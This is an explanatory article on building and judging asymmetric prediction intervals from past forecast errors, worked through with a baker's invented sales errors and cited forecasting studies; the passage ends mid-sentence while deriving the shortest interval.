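# Asymmetric prediction intervals around a point forecast, and how to judge them by coverage

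## What a prediction interval claims

A prediction interval is a range of values, calculated from past data, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. If a baker expects to sell between 95 and 116 loaves on Friday, that range is close to a prediction interval, but the baker would also need to state how often such ranges hold. Ronald Fisher derived an interval of this kind in 1935 for a new draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020), Proschan seems to have been the first to use the term "prediction interval", in 1953, because "confidence interval" already referred to something else.

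### The point forecast and its margins

The interval starts from a point forecast, a single number, such as 100 loaves, for a quantity nobody can observe yet. Many people want only that number. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand rather than a range. But too much stock costs money to hold and too little loses sales, and a single figure doesn't help the manager weigh those risks.

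Once Friday is over, the baker can calculate the forecast error, which is the actual value minus the point forecast. Sales of 112 give an error of +12, and sales of 97 give an error of −3. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

The baker's full statement is a point forecast of 100 and an interval from 95 to 116, with 80% coverage. The lower margin is the amount the baker subtracts from the point forecast, here 5, and the upper margin is the amount the baker adds, here 16. The two margins need not be equal. An actual value outside the interval is a miss, either a lower miss (below 95) or an upper miss (above 116).

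Write f for the point forecast, L for the lower margin and U for the upper margin. The interval runs from f − L to f + U. The actual value is f + e, where e is the forecast error, so it lies inside the interval exactly when

−L ≤ e ≤ U.

Whether an outcome misses the interval depends only on the forecast error and the margins. Sales of 93 against a forecast of 100 have an error of −7, which is below −5, so they are a lower miss. An error of −7 would also be a lower miss around a forecast of 60 or 140, as long as the baker uses the same margins there. Setting or judging a fixed pair of margins therefore requires only a list of forecast errors.

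### What the 80% refers to

The 80% is the target coverage, the share of future values that the interval should contain. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, where α, here 0.2, is the share of misses that the forecaster accepts. Many authors call it nominal coverage.

The percentage describes how often the method should succeed over many uses. If the baker issues an 80% interval every day for 1,000 days, always by the same method, about 800 of the actual values should fall inside their intervals and about 200 outside. This Friday's sales alone can't settle whether the 80% was right. Sales of 130 loaves would be one of the 200 misses the baker already expected, and sales of 101 loaves, inside the interval, would prove as little. *Predicting a Future Observation*, a set of statistics teaching notes, likewise bases the forecaster's confidence on a method that would succeed in the stated share of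 identical experiments.

The figure also leaves out how bad a miss can be. Sales of 117 and sales of 400 each count as one upper miss. The online book *Choice under uncertainty* calls the two ends of an interval a "best case" and a "worst case", though it adds that reality may still fall outside them. With an 80% interval that happens one time in five, so "worst case" is a misleading name for an endpoint.

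An 80% method can also be uneven. Suppose the baker's intervals hold on 90% of ordinary days but only 20% of Sundays. Over the week, coverage is (6 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 7 = 0.8, so the 80% claim is true but nearly useless on Sundays. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) warns that coverage can drop below the target for subsets of the data, such as certain ranges of the value being predicted. The average is taken over past data as well as future cases. Different batches of past errors would have given the baker different margins, some too narrow and some too wide, and the guarantee holds on average over such batches, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains.

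The percentage applies to each interval separately, not to several at once. In Chatfield's example, a forecaster wants a 95% interval for each month of the coming year. The chance that at least one of the twelve intervals misses the actual value is much greater than 5%. If misses in different months are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and for 80% intervals it is about 93%.

A prediction interval's stated probability is only as reliable as the model behind it, so its true coverage can differ from the target. Tian and colleagues call a method exact when its true coverage equals the target and conservative when its true coverage is at least the target. Many methods in common use are neither. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on a forecasting blog, reports on intervals from exponential smoothing models, which give the most recent observations the most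 weight. Intervals with a 95% target contained only 71% to 87% of the values in data that the models had not seen. Chatfield describes a worse case, in which Draper compared ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range with a percentage for a single new observation. People often confuse it with a confidence interval, which is also a range with a percentage but concerns a fixed quantity that nobody observes directly, usually the average of a whole population.

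*Predicting a Future Observation* has a short example with four diabetic rats. Each rat has an artificial pancreas. A researcher gives it a dose of glucose and measures its blood sugar an hour later, in milligrams per 100 millilitres: 266, 149, 161 and 220. The average is 199 and the sample standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the readings scatter, is about 54.4. With n for the number of rats, the two 95% intervals are

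- for the average of all such rats: 199 ± 3.18 × s × √(1/n)
- for the next rat: 199 ± 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier 3.18 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the difficulty of estimating the scatter from four animals. The term 1/n reflects doubt about where the true average lies. The extra 1 in the second formula is the next rat's own departure from that average, and no amount of data removes it. Suppose the researcher had measured 400 rats and found the same average and the same scatter (the multiplier would then be about 1.97):

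| 95% interval for | 4 rats | 400 rats |
|---|---|---|
| the average of all such rats | 112.5 to 285.5 | about 194 to 204 |
| the next rat | 5.6 to 392.4 | about 92 to 306 |

Taking "194 to 204" as the range for the next animal would be a serious mistake, because only about 8% of new rats would have readings in that range if readings follow a normal distribution.

Trained people make this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three preregistered randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants who saw only how precisely a study had estimated an average could substantially overestimate the effect of a treatment. Those who also saw how much individual outcomes vary judged it more accurately. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects*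 (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were willing to pay more for a treatment when they saw confidence intervals than when they saw prediction intervals. The terminology can add to the confusion, since some forecasting textbooks, as Chatfield notes, call a prediction interval a confidence interval.

Prediction intervals also differ from confidence intervals in that we can check them against outcomes, which is what lets us judge them by coverage. Once the next rat has been measured or Friday's sales are in, we can see whether the interval contained the value, and over many predictions we can count how often it did. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, points out that confidence intervals are harder to calibrate because the true value of the parameter is generally unknown.

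The rat example also shows why a formula may not be the best source of margins. A blood sugar of 5.6 is implausible for a living animal. The formula produces it by adding and subtracting the same amount, on the assumption that readings follow a normal distribution. A larger sample makes that assumption matter less for an average. The teaching notes caution that this does not hold for a single new observation, because measuring more rats does not change the distribution of the next rat's reading.

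### Why building and judging need different errors

The alternative is to set the interval's width from past forecast errors. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) presents this as the key idea of conformal prediction, a family of methods that do not assume a distribution. The past errors used to set the margins are the calibration sample. The test sample is a separate set of later errors, used only to judge those margins. The coverage rate is the share of values in a sample that fell inside their intervals, so 17 out of 20 is a coverage rate of 85%. A coverage test, in the sense of *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), compares that rate with the target.

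Coverage has to be measured on a separate sample because the margins fit the calibration sample by construction. Suppose a forecaster has 19 past errors and chooses margins that just reach the lowest and highest of them. The interval covers 100% of those errors, however good or bad the forecasts are. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks among them. It falls outside the interval only if it ranks lowest or highest, so the true coverage is 18/20, or 90%. The same counting gives the figures in Luko and Brown (2024) for intervals that assume no particular distribution: 91% coverage with 22 observations, and at least 39 observations for 95%.

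Less extreme margins have the same defect. If someone picks margins so that 80% of the calibration errors fit inside, that 80% rate is no evidence of how often future errors will fit, because the margins were chosen to produce it.

The problem also arises one step earlier, with the forecasting model itself. A model's errors tend to be too small on the data used to fit it, because it has already adapted to those data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook chapter, therefore says a model must be judged by its performance on new data. Chatfield reports that when he and Faraway fitted neural networks to a much-used set of airline data, the standard deviation of the errors was typically about twice as large on unseen data as on the fitting data, and the ratio was larger still for the more complicated networks. A careful forecaster therefore needs three batches of data, one to fit the model,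 one to set the margins and one to test them. As early as 1971, Williams and Goodman proposed fitting a method to the first part of the past data and forecasting the second part, and they took their interval limits directly from the resulting errors. For monthly counts of business telephone lines, those errors had a lopsided distribution, closer to a gamma curve than to a normal one.

A forecaster who widens the margins until coverage on the test sample looks right has used that sample for calibration, and needs new forecast errors for a fair check. Even an untouched test sample gives only an estimate of the true coverage, because it is finite, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) stresses.

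### The data for the worked example

One small data set serves for all the arithmetic from here on. One can think of the numbers as the baker's errors, in loaves. The calibration sample has 19 of them:

−6, −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16, 24

The test sample has 20:

−7, −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 16, 19

Both lists are invented, rounded to whole numbers and sorted by size. They are skewed upward, as errors in forecasting demand or prices often are. In the calibration sample nine errors are negative, nine are positive and one is zero, so the baker's forecast was too high as often as it was too low. But it was never more than 6 loaves too high, and it was once 24 loaves too low, so the average error is about +2.6. The test sample has a similar shape, with errors from −7 to 19 and an average of +2.7. Sales cannot drop below zero,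 but a sudden rush can push them far above the forecast. Chatfield reports the same upward skew, particularly for annual economic series that cannot go negative and that grow steadily.

The target coverage is 80%, so α is 0.2. With these numbers, we can work out how large each margin has to be, how the misses split between the two sides, and how many more values a wider interval would contain. We can also ask how much we can learn about the true coverage from 20 test errors, what to do with an error that lands exactly on an endpoint, and when a narrow interval with more misses is better than a wide one with fewer.

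## Getting the lower and upper margins from past errors

### The textbook formula

Most forecasters get their margins from a formula. With f for the point forecast, the interval is

f ± z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error and z comes from the normal distribution (1.28 for 80% coverage, 1.96 for 95%). The baker's 19 calibration errors have a standard deviation of about 7.95. Each margin is therefore 1.28 × 7.95, or 10.2 loaves, and a forecast of 100 becomes an interval from 89.8 to 110.2.

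For many models, theory also gives σ several steps ahead. In simple exponential smoothing, if λ is the weight on the latest observation, the error variance h steps ahead is 1 + (h − 1)λ² times the one-step variance. With λ = 0.3, the margins ten steps ahead are about 1.35 times the one-step margins. Chatfield warns against a popular shortcut that multiplies the one-step variance by h whatever the model. This is correct only for a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a fresh random step. In the example above, it would make the ten-step margins about 3.2 times the one-step margins.

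The formula gives the stated coverage if the model is right for the data, the forecasts are unbiased (the errors average zero) and the errors are normally distributed. The baker's errors average +2.6 and have a long upper tail, so at least two of those conditions look doubtful. The formula's lower margin of 10.2 is more than the baker has ever needed, since the forecast was never more than 6 loaves too high. The interval contains 16 of the 19 errors, which seems about right for an 80% interval, but the three it misses (12, 16 and 24) are all above the upper margin.

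Adding the average past error to the forecast before applying the margins corrects the interval's bias but not its shape. The baker's interval then runs from 7.6 below the original forecast to 12.8 above it.

### Replaying the forecasts on past data

Williams and Goodman (1971) took the interval limits directly from the forecast errors on the later part of a series, without assuming a distribution for those errors. After each set of forecasts, they added one observation to the fitting data and refitted the method, repeating this until the data ran out. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, wrote that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported an application since 1971.

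Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, worked out when the procedure is valid and tested it. Their version has four steps:

1. Choose a forecasting method and a window length w, for example 30 observations.
2. Go back to the earliest point in the data that has w observations behind it. Fit the method to those, forecast the value τ steps later and record the error.
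3. Move forward one step, drop the oldest observation, and repeat to the end of the data. A series of n observations yields n − τ − w + 1 errors.
4. Sort the errors, pick a low one and a high one, and add both to the new forecast.

A series of 120 observations with a window of 30 gives 90 errors for one-step forecasts and 81 for ten-step forecasts.

Unlike Williams and Goodman, Lee and Scholtes keep the fitting window at a fixed length, w. If the fitting data keep growing, the model's parameter estimates become more precise, and the early errors are larger than the later ones for that reason alone. With a fixed window, every forecast comes from a model fitted to the same amount of data, so the errors are comparable. A shorter window leaves more errors to sort, but a longer one gives better forecasts, so the choice of w is a compromise. For 120 observations, Lee and Scholtes found that windows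 of 20 to 30 worked acceptably.

For the baker's 19 errors and an 80% target, the low error is the 2nd smallest and the high error is the 18th smallest:

−6, **−5**, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, **16**, 24

The lower margin is 5 and the upper margin is 16, which gives the interval from 95 to 116 that the baker stated for Friday. This calculation doesn't require a good forecasting model, or any model at all. Lee and Scholtes point out that it works equally well for forecasts that include human judgement, for which no formula for σ exists.

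### Why errors from the fitting data are too small

Fitting a model partly adapts it to the data, so the errors have to come from observations that were not used to fit it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, call intervals built from the fitting errors "naive" and expect them to contain new outcomes less often than intended. A model flexible enough to pass through every past sales figure would have fitting errors of exactly zero, so its margins would be zero too.

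Intervals based on fitted errors can hold fewer later observations than intended, though the shortfall varies. Gardner calculated standard deviations from the fitted errors of 111 series from the M-competition, a large forecasting contest of the early 1980s. His 90% intervals, which used the normal distribution, held only 72.9% of later observations, and his 95% intervals held 79.1%. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, which used all 1,001 series, reports that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during fitting and much higher in forecasting.

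Gardner replaced z with a multiplier from the Chebyshev inequality, under which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. For 90% coverage the multiplier is √10, or 3.16, instead of 1.64. His 90% intervals then contained 90.8% of later values. Coverage came this close to 90% because two errors offset each other, a standard deviation that is too small and a multiplier that is far too large. Gardner says much the same and gives no guarantee for other data. On series with fewer than 20 fitted observations, the 90% intervals contained 71.8% of later values.

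Statnett, which runs Norway's power grid, made a cleaner comparison. Its analysts forecast the flow that one electricity market adds to the cables between Norway and Denmark, and tested 80% intervals on about 5,600 later observations. Intervals with margins from the fitting errors covered 74% of the observations and averaged 146 megawatts wide, while those with margins from errors on unseen data covered 79.9% and averaged 175 megawatts.

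Margins from fitting errors sometimes give coverage as good as margins from held-out errors. Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics*, built intervals around a neural network's forecasts of how droplet sizes in a cloud evolve. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 88.6% using margins from the fitting errors and 87.4% using margins from held-out errors. The model had apparently not fitted much of the noise, and holding data back left fewer cases to fit it on.

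### The exact coverage of two ranked errors

The counting that gave 90% for the interval from the lowest to the highest of 19 errors also works for an interval between errors of any two ranks. The n past errors divide the number line into n + 1 gaps: one below the lowest error, one above the highest, and n − 1 between neighbours. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it lands in each gap with probability 1/(n + 1).

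An interval that runs from the r-th smallest past error to the s-th smallest spans s − r gaps. Therefore

true coverage = (s − r) / (n + 1).

For the baker this is (18 − 2)/20 = 16/20, or exactly 80%. Two of the 20 gaps lie below −5 and two lie above +16, so the next error has a 10% chance of being a lower miss and the same chance of being an upper miss. Other pairs of ranks can also give 80% but divide the misses differently.

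Seventeen of the 19 calibration errors (89%) lie between −5 and +16, including the two at the endpoints.

The proof holds for any shape of distribution and any quality of forecast, provided no two errors are equal. The baker counts whole loaves, so ties happen, and a new error may be exactly −5 or +16. If the baker treats those values as inside the interval, ties can only raise the coverage above 80%.

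Authors round the ranks differently, which can change the coverage. Barber and colleagues use α−(n + 1) rounded down for the lower rank and (1 − α+)(n + 1) rounded up for the upper, where n is the number of errors and α− and α+ are the lower and upper miss shares. Lee and Scholtes multiply the number of errors by 0.1 and by 0.9, round down and add one. With 19 errors, both rules give the 2nd and 18th ranks. With 90 errors, Barber and colleagues' rule gives the 9th and 82nd, for a coverage of 73/91 or 80.2%, while Lee and Scholtes' gives the 10th and 82nd, for 72/91 or 79.1%.

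An 80% interval with equal miss shares needs at least nine past errors. With exactly nine, the lowest and highest errors set its endpoints. With eight, the lower rank is 0.9, which rounds down to zero, and no error has that rank. By Barber and colleagues' convention, the margin is then infinite.

### Split conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Fitting a model on one part of the data and ranking its errors on another is now called split conformal prediction. The most common form ranks the errors by absolute size and uses the same margin on both sides. The 16th smallest of the baker's absolute errors is 9, so this form gives an interval from 91 to 109. Its guaranteed coverage is also 80%, by the same counting argument, and it is narrower than the interval from 95 to 116. But all three calibration errors outside it (12, 16 and 24) are upper misses. The baker's method, which gives 95 to 116,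 is split conformal prediction with signed errors. Katona and colleagues chose signed errors because amounts of water in a droplet-size class cannot be negative and are often near zero, where equal margins make little sense.

When the data are split, observations used to rank errors cannot also be used to fit the model. The jackknife avoids this by fitting the model n times, each time leaving out one observation and recording the error on it. The forecaster then ranks these n errors and adds a low one and a high one to the forecast from the full model. The full model differs slightly from the models that produced the errors. The difference is usually negligible, but it may not be if the fitting method is unstable, so that removing one observation changes the forecasts a great deal. Barber and colleagues construct an artificial case in which the ordinary jackknife has a coverage of zero.

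Their jackknife+ allows for the instability by also using the n partial models to forecast the new case. Suppose the baker's full model forecasts 100 loaves for Friday. The model fitted without last Tuesday forecasts 102 for Friday, and its forecast for Tuesday was 4 too high. Tuesday's value is then 100 − 4 = 96 in the ordinary jackknife and 102 − 4 = 98 in the jackknife+. The endpoints are the 2nd and 18th smallest of the 19 days' values. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data, and they extend the proof to the version with signed errors and unequal miss shares.

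For an 80% target, that guarantees only 60% coverage, though the worst case seems to be rare. In the paper's tests on three real data sets, with 200 training observations, three kinds of model and a 90% target, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both had coverage extremely close to 90%. Split conformal prediction also did reasonably well, but its intervals were sometimes much wider. These tests used absolute errors.

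### When the next error is not like the past ones

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which is least likely to hold in forecasting because conditions sometimes change after calibration. Gardner shows a quarterly series whose trend turned just after the 56 quarters used for fitting, and the normal 95% intervals contained only three of the next eight values. Ranking old errors does not protect against such changes. If a rival bakery closed and all the baker's errors rose by 10 loaves, five of the 19 calibration errors would exceed the upper margin of 16, where only one did before.

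Errors close together in time may also resemble each other even when nothing has changed permanently. A cold spell, for instance, can leave the baker's forecasts too high for several days in a row. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) asked why split conformal prediction still performs well on so many time series. They simulated errors correlated over t steps, with n calibration errors and a 90% target, and averaged each result over a million trials. Coverage fell below 90% by an amount that looked proportional to t/n. They then proved a bound of that kind for a wide class of stationary series, meaning series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. An earlier bound was of order √(t/n). If the dependence lasts 5 steps and there are 100 calibration errors, the older bound allows a loss of about 22 percentage points and the newer one about 5,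 ignoring constants.

Intuitively, only the last few calibration errors are close enough to the next one to be related to it, and the rest behave nearly as if they were exchangeable. Dependence between errors therefore affects coverage less when the calibration sample is long. With only 19 errors, dependence lasting two days could lower the baker's coverage by roughly ten percentage points.

To keep its margins up to date, Statnett tried using only the 20 errors immediately before each forecast. Coverage dropped to 56%. Twenty exchangeable errors would have given between 71% and 81%, depending on how the ranks are rounded, so the small number of errors cannot explain the whole drop. The cables also alternated between calm and volatile periods too quickly for the margins to adjust. In one stretch, the interval narrowed only after the forecasts had been perfect for about five hours.

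The jackknife is less reliable here than splitting. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 observations of a simple series in which neighbouring values share part of their noise, and forecast each value from the most similar past cases. Split conformal prediction stayed near its 90% target, while the jackknife fell well short, most of all when each observation had many dimensions. This happens because, when the jackknife leaves out a Tuesday, the model still learns from Wednesday, which shares some of Tuesday's noise, whereas a forecast for tomorrow has no later day to learn from. They propose also leaving out a window of the following days. In the simulations, this raised coverage to about the level of split conformal prediction, with smaller prediction regions.

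### Lee and Scholtes's tests

Lee and Scholtes compared three ways of making an 80% interval: the textbook formula, the normal formula centred on the average past error and using the errors' spread, and the ranked past errors. They generated series of 120 observations from three known processes, with a window of 30. For each of 1,000 series they drew 1,000 possible futures and counted how many fell inside the interval. The shocks were normal, exponential (strongly skewed upward) or a mixture with two peaks. In these first simulations the forecaster had the right type of model. The table gives average coverage for the process in which each value is 0.85 times the previous one plus a shock.

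| Shocks | Steps ahead | Textbook formula | Normal, centred on past errors | Ranked past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Normal | 10 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| Exponential | 1 | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Exponential | 10 | 76.1% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Two peaks | 1 | 89.7% | 88.0% | 76.7% |
| Two peaks | 10 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% |

When shocks are normal, the ranked-errors method does slightly worse than the other two because it doesn't use the fact that the shocks are normal. When shocks are exponential, the formula's interval covers 89% of outcomes one step ahead instead of 80%. Exponential shocks with mean zero and standard deviation 1 never fall below −1, but the interval starts at −1.28, so no outcomes fall below it and about 10% fall above it. The baker's interval from 89.8 to 110.2 has the same problem.

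Intervals built from the ranked errors have coverage closer to the target one step ahead, but always below it. Some of the shortfall comes from the rounding rule, which would give 79.1% coverage with 90 errors and 78.0% with 81 even if the errors were exchangeable. Ten steps ahead, the errors are also far from exchangeable. Two consecutive ten-step errors share nine of their ten shocks, so 81 of them carry much less information than 81 errors with no shocks in common.

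In the second set of simulations the shocks were normal and the forecaster used the wrong model. When the researchers added a constant bias of one standard deviation to the forecasts, intervals from the textbook formula covered 59.5% of outcomes one step ahead, and intervals from the ranked errors covered 78.2%. When they forecast a stationary series as if it were a random walk, the formula covered 91.6% ten steps ahead and the ranked errors 76.3%. When they forecast a random walk as if it were stationary, the formula covered 67.5% and the ranked errors 71.2%. Such mistakes are easy to make, since a standard test at the 5% level failed to rule out a random walk in about 70% of the series simulated from the stationary process in the table.

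Exchange rates are a natural test because economists have argued for decades over whether they follow a random walk. Lee and Scholtes took monthly inflation-adjusted rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies. They used each 120-month window to calculate intervals for the next ten months, then moved the window forward by one month. This gave 317 intervals per forecast horizon for five of the currencies and 183 for the other four. They did this with two forecasting models, a random walk and a model in which the rate drifts back towards its average.

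One month ahead, with the second model and an 80% target, the intervals from ranked past errors covered between 76% (Canada) and 84% (Japan and France) of outcomes. The textbook formula covered between 76% and 83%, so the two methods did about equally well. Further ahead, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the choice of model and varied widely from country to country, while the intervals from past errors were much the same with either model.

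Lee and Scholtes conclude that forecasts up to ten steps ahead need at least 120 observations. That minimum seems a little low, because in their simulations with exactly 120 observations and the right type of model, intervals built from the ranked errors covered between 73% and 77% of outcomes ten steps ahead. They also ask forecasters to remove trends and seasonal patterns first, since the theory requires a stationary series.

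The main limitation is that the margins do not depend on current conditions. The baker uses the same margins of 5 and 16 loaves for a quiet Tuesday and for the eve of a public holiday. In the exchange-rate data, the intervals had good average coverage, but in a few cases they failed a test of whether misses occur at the right rate and independently of each other. Statnett's cables sometimes have no spare capacity in one direction, which makes flow that way physically impossible, but the interval still includes it. Fixing this requires margins that change from case to case.

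Chatfield discusses most of these weaknesses but still generally prefers a formula where one exists, because it is simple. That is a reasonable choice for a short series with roughly normal errors and a well-understood model, but a poor one for the baker.

### Other ways to get unequal margins

Several methods fall between the normal formula and the ranked errors, because they assume a particular shape for the error distribution but let it be lopsided. The simplest keeps the normal formula but estimates the spread separately on each side. Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2016) describe it in *Asymmetric prediction intervals using half moment of distribution* as an alternative to their own proposal. The baker's nine negative errors have a root mean square of 3.65, and the nine positive ones 11.28. Multiplying each by 1.28 gives margins of 4.7 and 14.5.

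Svetunkov and Kourentzes propose the half moment, which averages the square roots of the errors instead of their squares, again separately for each side, and then rescales the result to match a standard deviation. A single huge error counts for much less this way, so the baker's error of 24 loses most of its influence and the margins become 5.4 and 12.5. Whether that is desirable depends on whether such days will come again, a question they also raise.

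Their evidence is mixed. They measured how far each method's endpoints fell from the data's actual quantiles. On sales of 12 heavily promoted products over 52 test weeks, the total distance was 3.85 for the ordinary formula, 3.78 for separate standard deviations and 2.79 for the best version of the half moment. Separate standard deviations improved the lower endpoint but made the upper one worse. In their simulations, the asymmetric methods mostly did better on skewed data. But separate standard deviations also beat the ordinary formula on normal data, even with samples of 10,000, where the ordinary formula should be almost exactly right. This is hard to explain and makes the simulations difficult to rely on.

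A two-piece normal distribution does something similar with a proper probability curve. It joins the left half of one normal curve, with spread σ₁, to the right half of another, with spread σ₂, and scales them to meet at the peak. The share of the distribution below the peak is then σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). With σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 10, a third of the errors fall below the peak, and the 80% interval with 10% missing on each side runs from 5.2 below the peak to 14.4 above it. Unlike the baker's separate spreads, this curve has no sudden jump in the middle, but its three parameters are hard to estimate from few errors. The two-piece normal that makes the baker's 19 errors most probable has its peak at −6, the lowest error, and no left half at all. Its 80% interval, from −4.5 to +13.0, isn't absurd, but the curve itself is implausible.

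The third approach is to make a symmetric interval for the logarithm of the variable and convert the endpoints back. Chatfield notes that the conversion doesn't change the interval's coverage probability. The logarithm preserves order, so a value lies between the converted limits exactly when its logarithm lies between the logarithmic ones. However, a point forecast that is unbiased for the logarithm will be biased for the variable after conversion.

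If the margin on the logarithmic scale is m, the interval around a point forecast f runs from f × e^(−m) to f × e^m. With f = 100 and m = 0.5, the interval is 61 to 165, so the lower margin is 39 and the upper margin is 65. The lower limit is never negative, which is useful for a quantity such as blood sugar that can't be negative either. For the four diabetic rats, this method gives an interval of about 74 to 507 instead of 5.6 to 392.4.

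The logarithmic method does little for the baker, because the upper margin is always e^m times the lower one, and the two are nearly equal whenever the errors are small compared with the forecast. If the baker had forecast 100 loaves every day, the method would give a lower margin of 9.1 and an upper margin of 10.0. For the upper margin to be 3.2 times the lower one, as 16 is to 5, the interval would have to run from 31 to 320 loaves. Logarithms suit errors that are proportional to the forecast, and the baker's skew has some other cause, such as an occasional rush.

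| Method | Lower margin | Upper margin |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Normal formula, centred on the average error | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 2nd and 18th ranked errors | 5 | 16 |
| Separate standard deviations | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Half moment | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| Two-piece normal | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Logarithms (forecast always 100) | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The four methods that allow each side its own shape all give a lower margin of about 5. Their upper margins differ by up to 3.5 loaves, because the baker has only a handful of large errors. Of the methods in the table, only the ranked errors have a coverage that holds for any distribution, but each of their margins depends on a single observation. If the second-largest error had been 20 instead of 16, the upper margin would be 20.

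### When nearly all the errors have the same sign

The margins can also come out negative. Suppose a school opens near the bakery, daily sales rise by 8 loaves, and the baker goes on forecasting as before. After 19 days the errors are the old ones plus 8:

2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 32

The 2nd smallest error is +3 and the 18th is +24, so a forecast of 100 now has an interval from 103 to 124, which does not contain 100. The lower margin, the amount subtracted from the forecast, is −3. With 19 errors and these ranks, the lower margin is negative whenever at most one error is zero or below.

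The interval from 103 to 124 is correct even though it excludes the point forecast of 100. The counting argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so the coverage is still 16/20. An actual value of 100 would mean an error of zero, which is lower than all 19 past errors. If the baker sets the negative margin to zero so that the interval includes the forecast, it becomes 100 to 124. Its coverage rises to between 85% and 90%, but the added stretch from 100 to 103 contains only one past error. A symmetric interval is worse. The 16th smallest absolute error is 17, which gives 83 to 117. No past error falls in the lowest 19 loaves of that range, and the errors of 20, 24 and 32 all fall above it.

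The problem is the point forecast. The median of the new errors is 8, so the baker should forecast 108. The errors then return to the original list and the margins to 5 and 16, and the interval is still 103 to 124. The same thing happens in Lee and Scholtes's simulation with a constant bias. Ranking the errors corrected the interval without anyone having to notice the bias, but anyone who used only the point forecast would still have been wrong by a full standard deviation.

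## Dividing the misses between the two sides

### Four intervals with the same coverage

After choosing an 80% target, the baker still has to decide how many of the misses should be lower misses and how many upper ones. Several intervals have the right coverage. Any two past errors 16 ranks apart give exactly 80%, and the baker's 19 calibration errors contain three such pairs. The interval from 91 to 109, based on absolute errors, is a fourth. Around Friday's forecast of 100 loaves, the four are:

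| Interval | Errors at the endpoints | Width | Lower miss share | Upper miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 to 109 | −9 and +9 | 18 | depends on the errors | depends on the errors |
| 94 to 112 | −6 (1st) and +12 (17th) | 18 | 5% | 15% |
| 95 to 116 | −5 (2nd) and +16 (18th) | 21 | 10% | 10% |
| 96 to 124 | −4 (3rd) and +24 (19th) | 28 | 15% | 5% |

The forecaster divides α, here 20%, into two miss shares, α− for the lower side and α+ for the upper side. For the interval from 94 to 112, one of the 20 equally likely gaps lies below the lower endpoint and three lie above the upper one, so the shares are 5% and 15%. For the interval from 91 to 109, we know only the total, because ranking errors by absolute size ignores their sign. Judging by the calibration sample, nearly all its misses would fall above the upper endpoint.

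The 20% of misses can even all fall on one side. "At most 109 loaves" (set by the 16th error) and "at least 96 loaves" (set by the 4th) also have 80% coverage.

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, set a separate limit for each side. The chance of a lower miss must be at most α− and the chance of an upper miss at most α+. If α− and α+ add up to α, an interval that meets both limits has coverage of at least 1 − α. An interval can reach that coverage without meeting both limits. For example, one with 20% upper misses and no lower misses meets an 80% coverage target but exceeds any upper limit below 20%.

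### Symmetric, equal-tailed and shortest intervals

Three ways of choosing among these intervals have names:

- A symmetric interval has equal margins on both sides of the point forecast. The baker's runs from 91 to 109.
- An equal-tailed interval has equal miss shares, α/2 on each side. The baker's runs from 95 to 116.
- The shortest interval is the narrowest one that reaches the target coverage. Among the baker's three ranked pairs, it runs from 94 to 112.

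If the errors have a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero, all three intervals are the same. They differ when the distribution is skewed, and a biased forecast also makes the symmetric interval differ from the other two.

To find the shortest interval, we can shift both endpoints along the baker's ranked errors. Moving the endpoints of the interval from 95 to 116 down one rank gives 94 to 112. This removes the 4-loaf stretch between the errors +12 and +16 and adds the 1-loaf stretch between −6 and −5. The next error has a 5% chance of landing in each stretch, so the coverage stays at 80% while the interval becomes 3 loaves narrower. Moving the original endpoints up one rank instead, to 96 and 124, removes 1 loaf at the bottom and adds 8 at the top.

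What matters is the density, the probability per loaf. It is about 5% per loaf at the lower end and about 1.25% per loaf at the upper end, so the baker gains by moving the interval down. In general, let f be the density of the errors and let the interval run from a to b. If a moves up by a small amount da, the interval loses probability f(a) × da. To keep the coverage, b must move up by an amount db with f(b) × db = f(a) × da. The width then changes by

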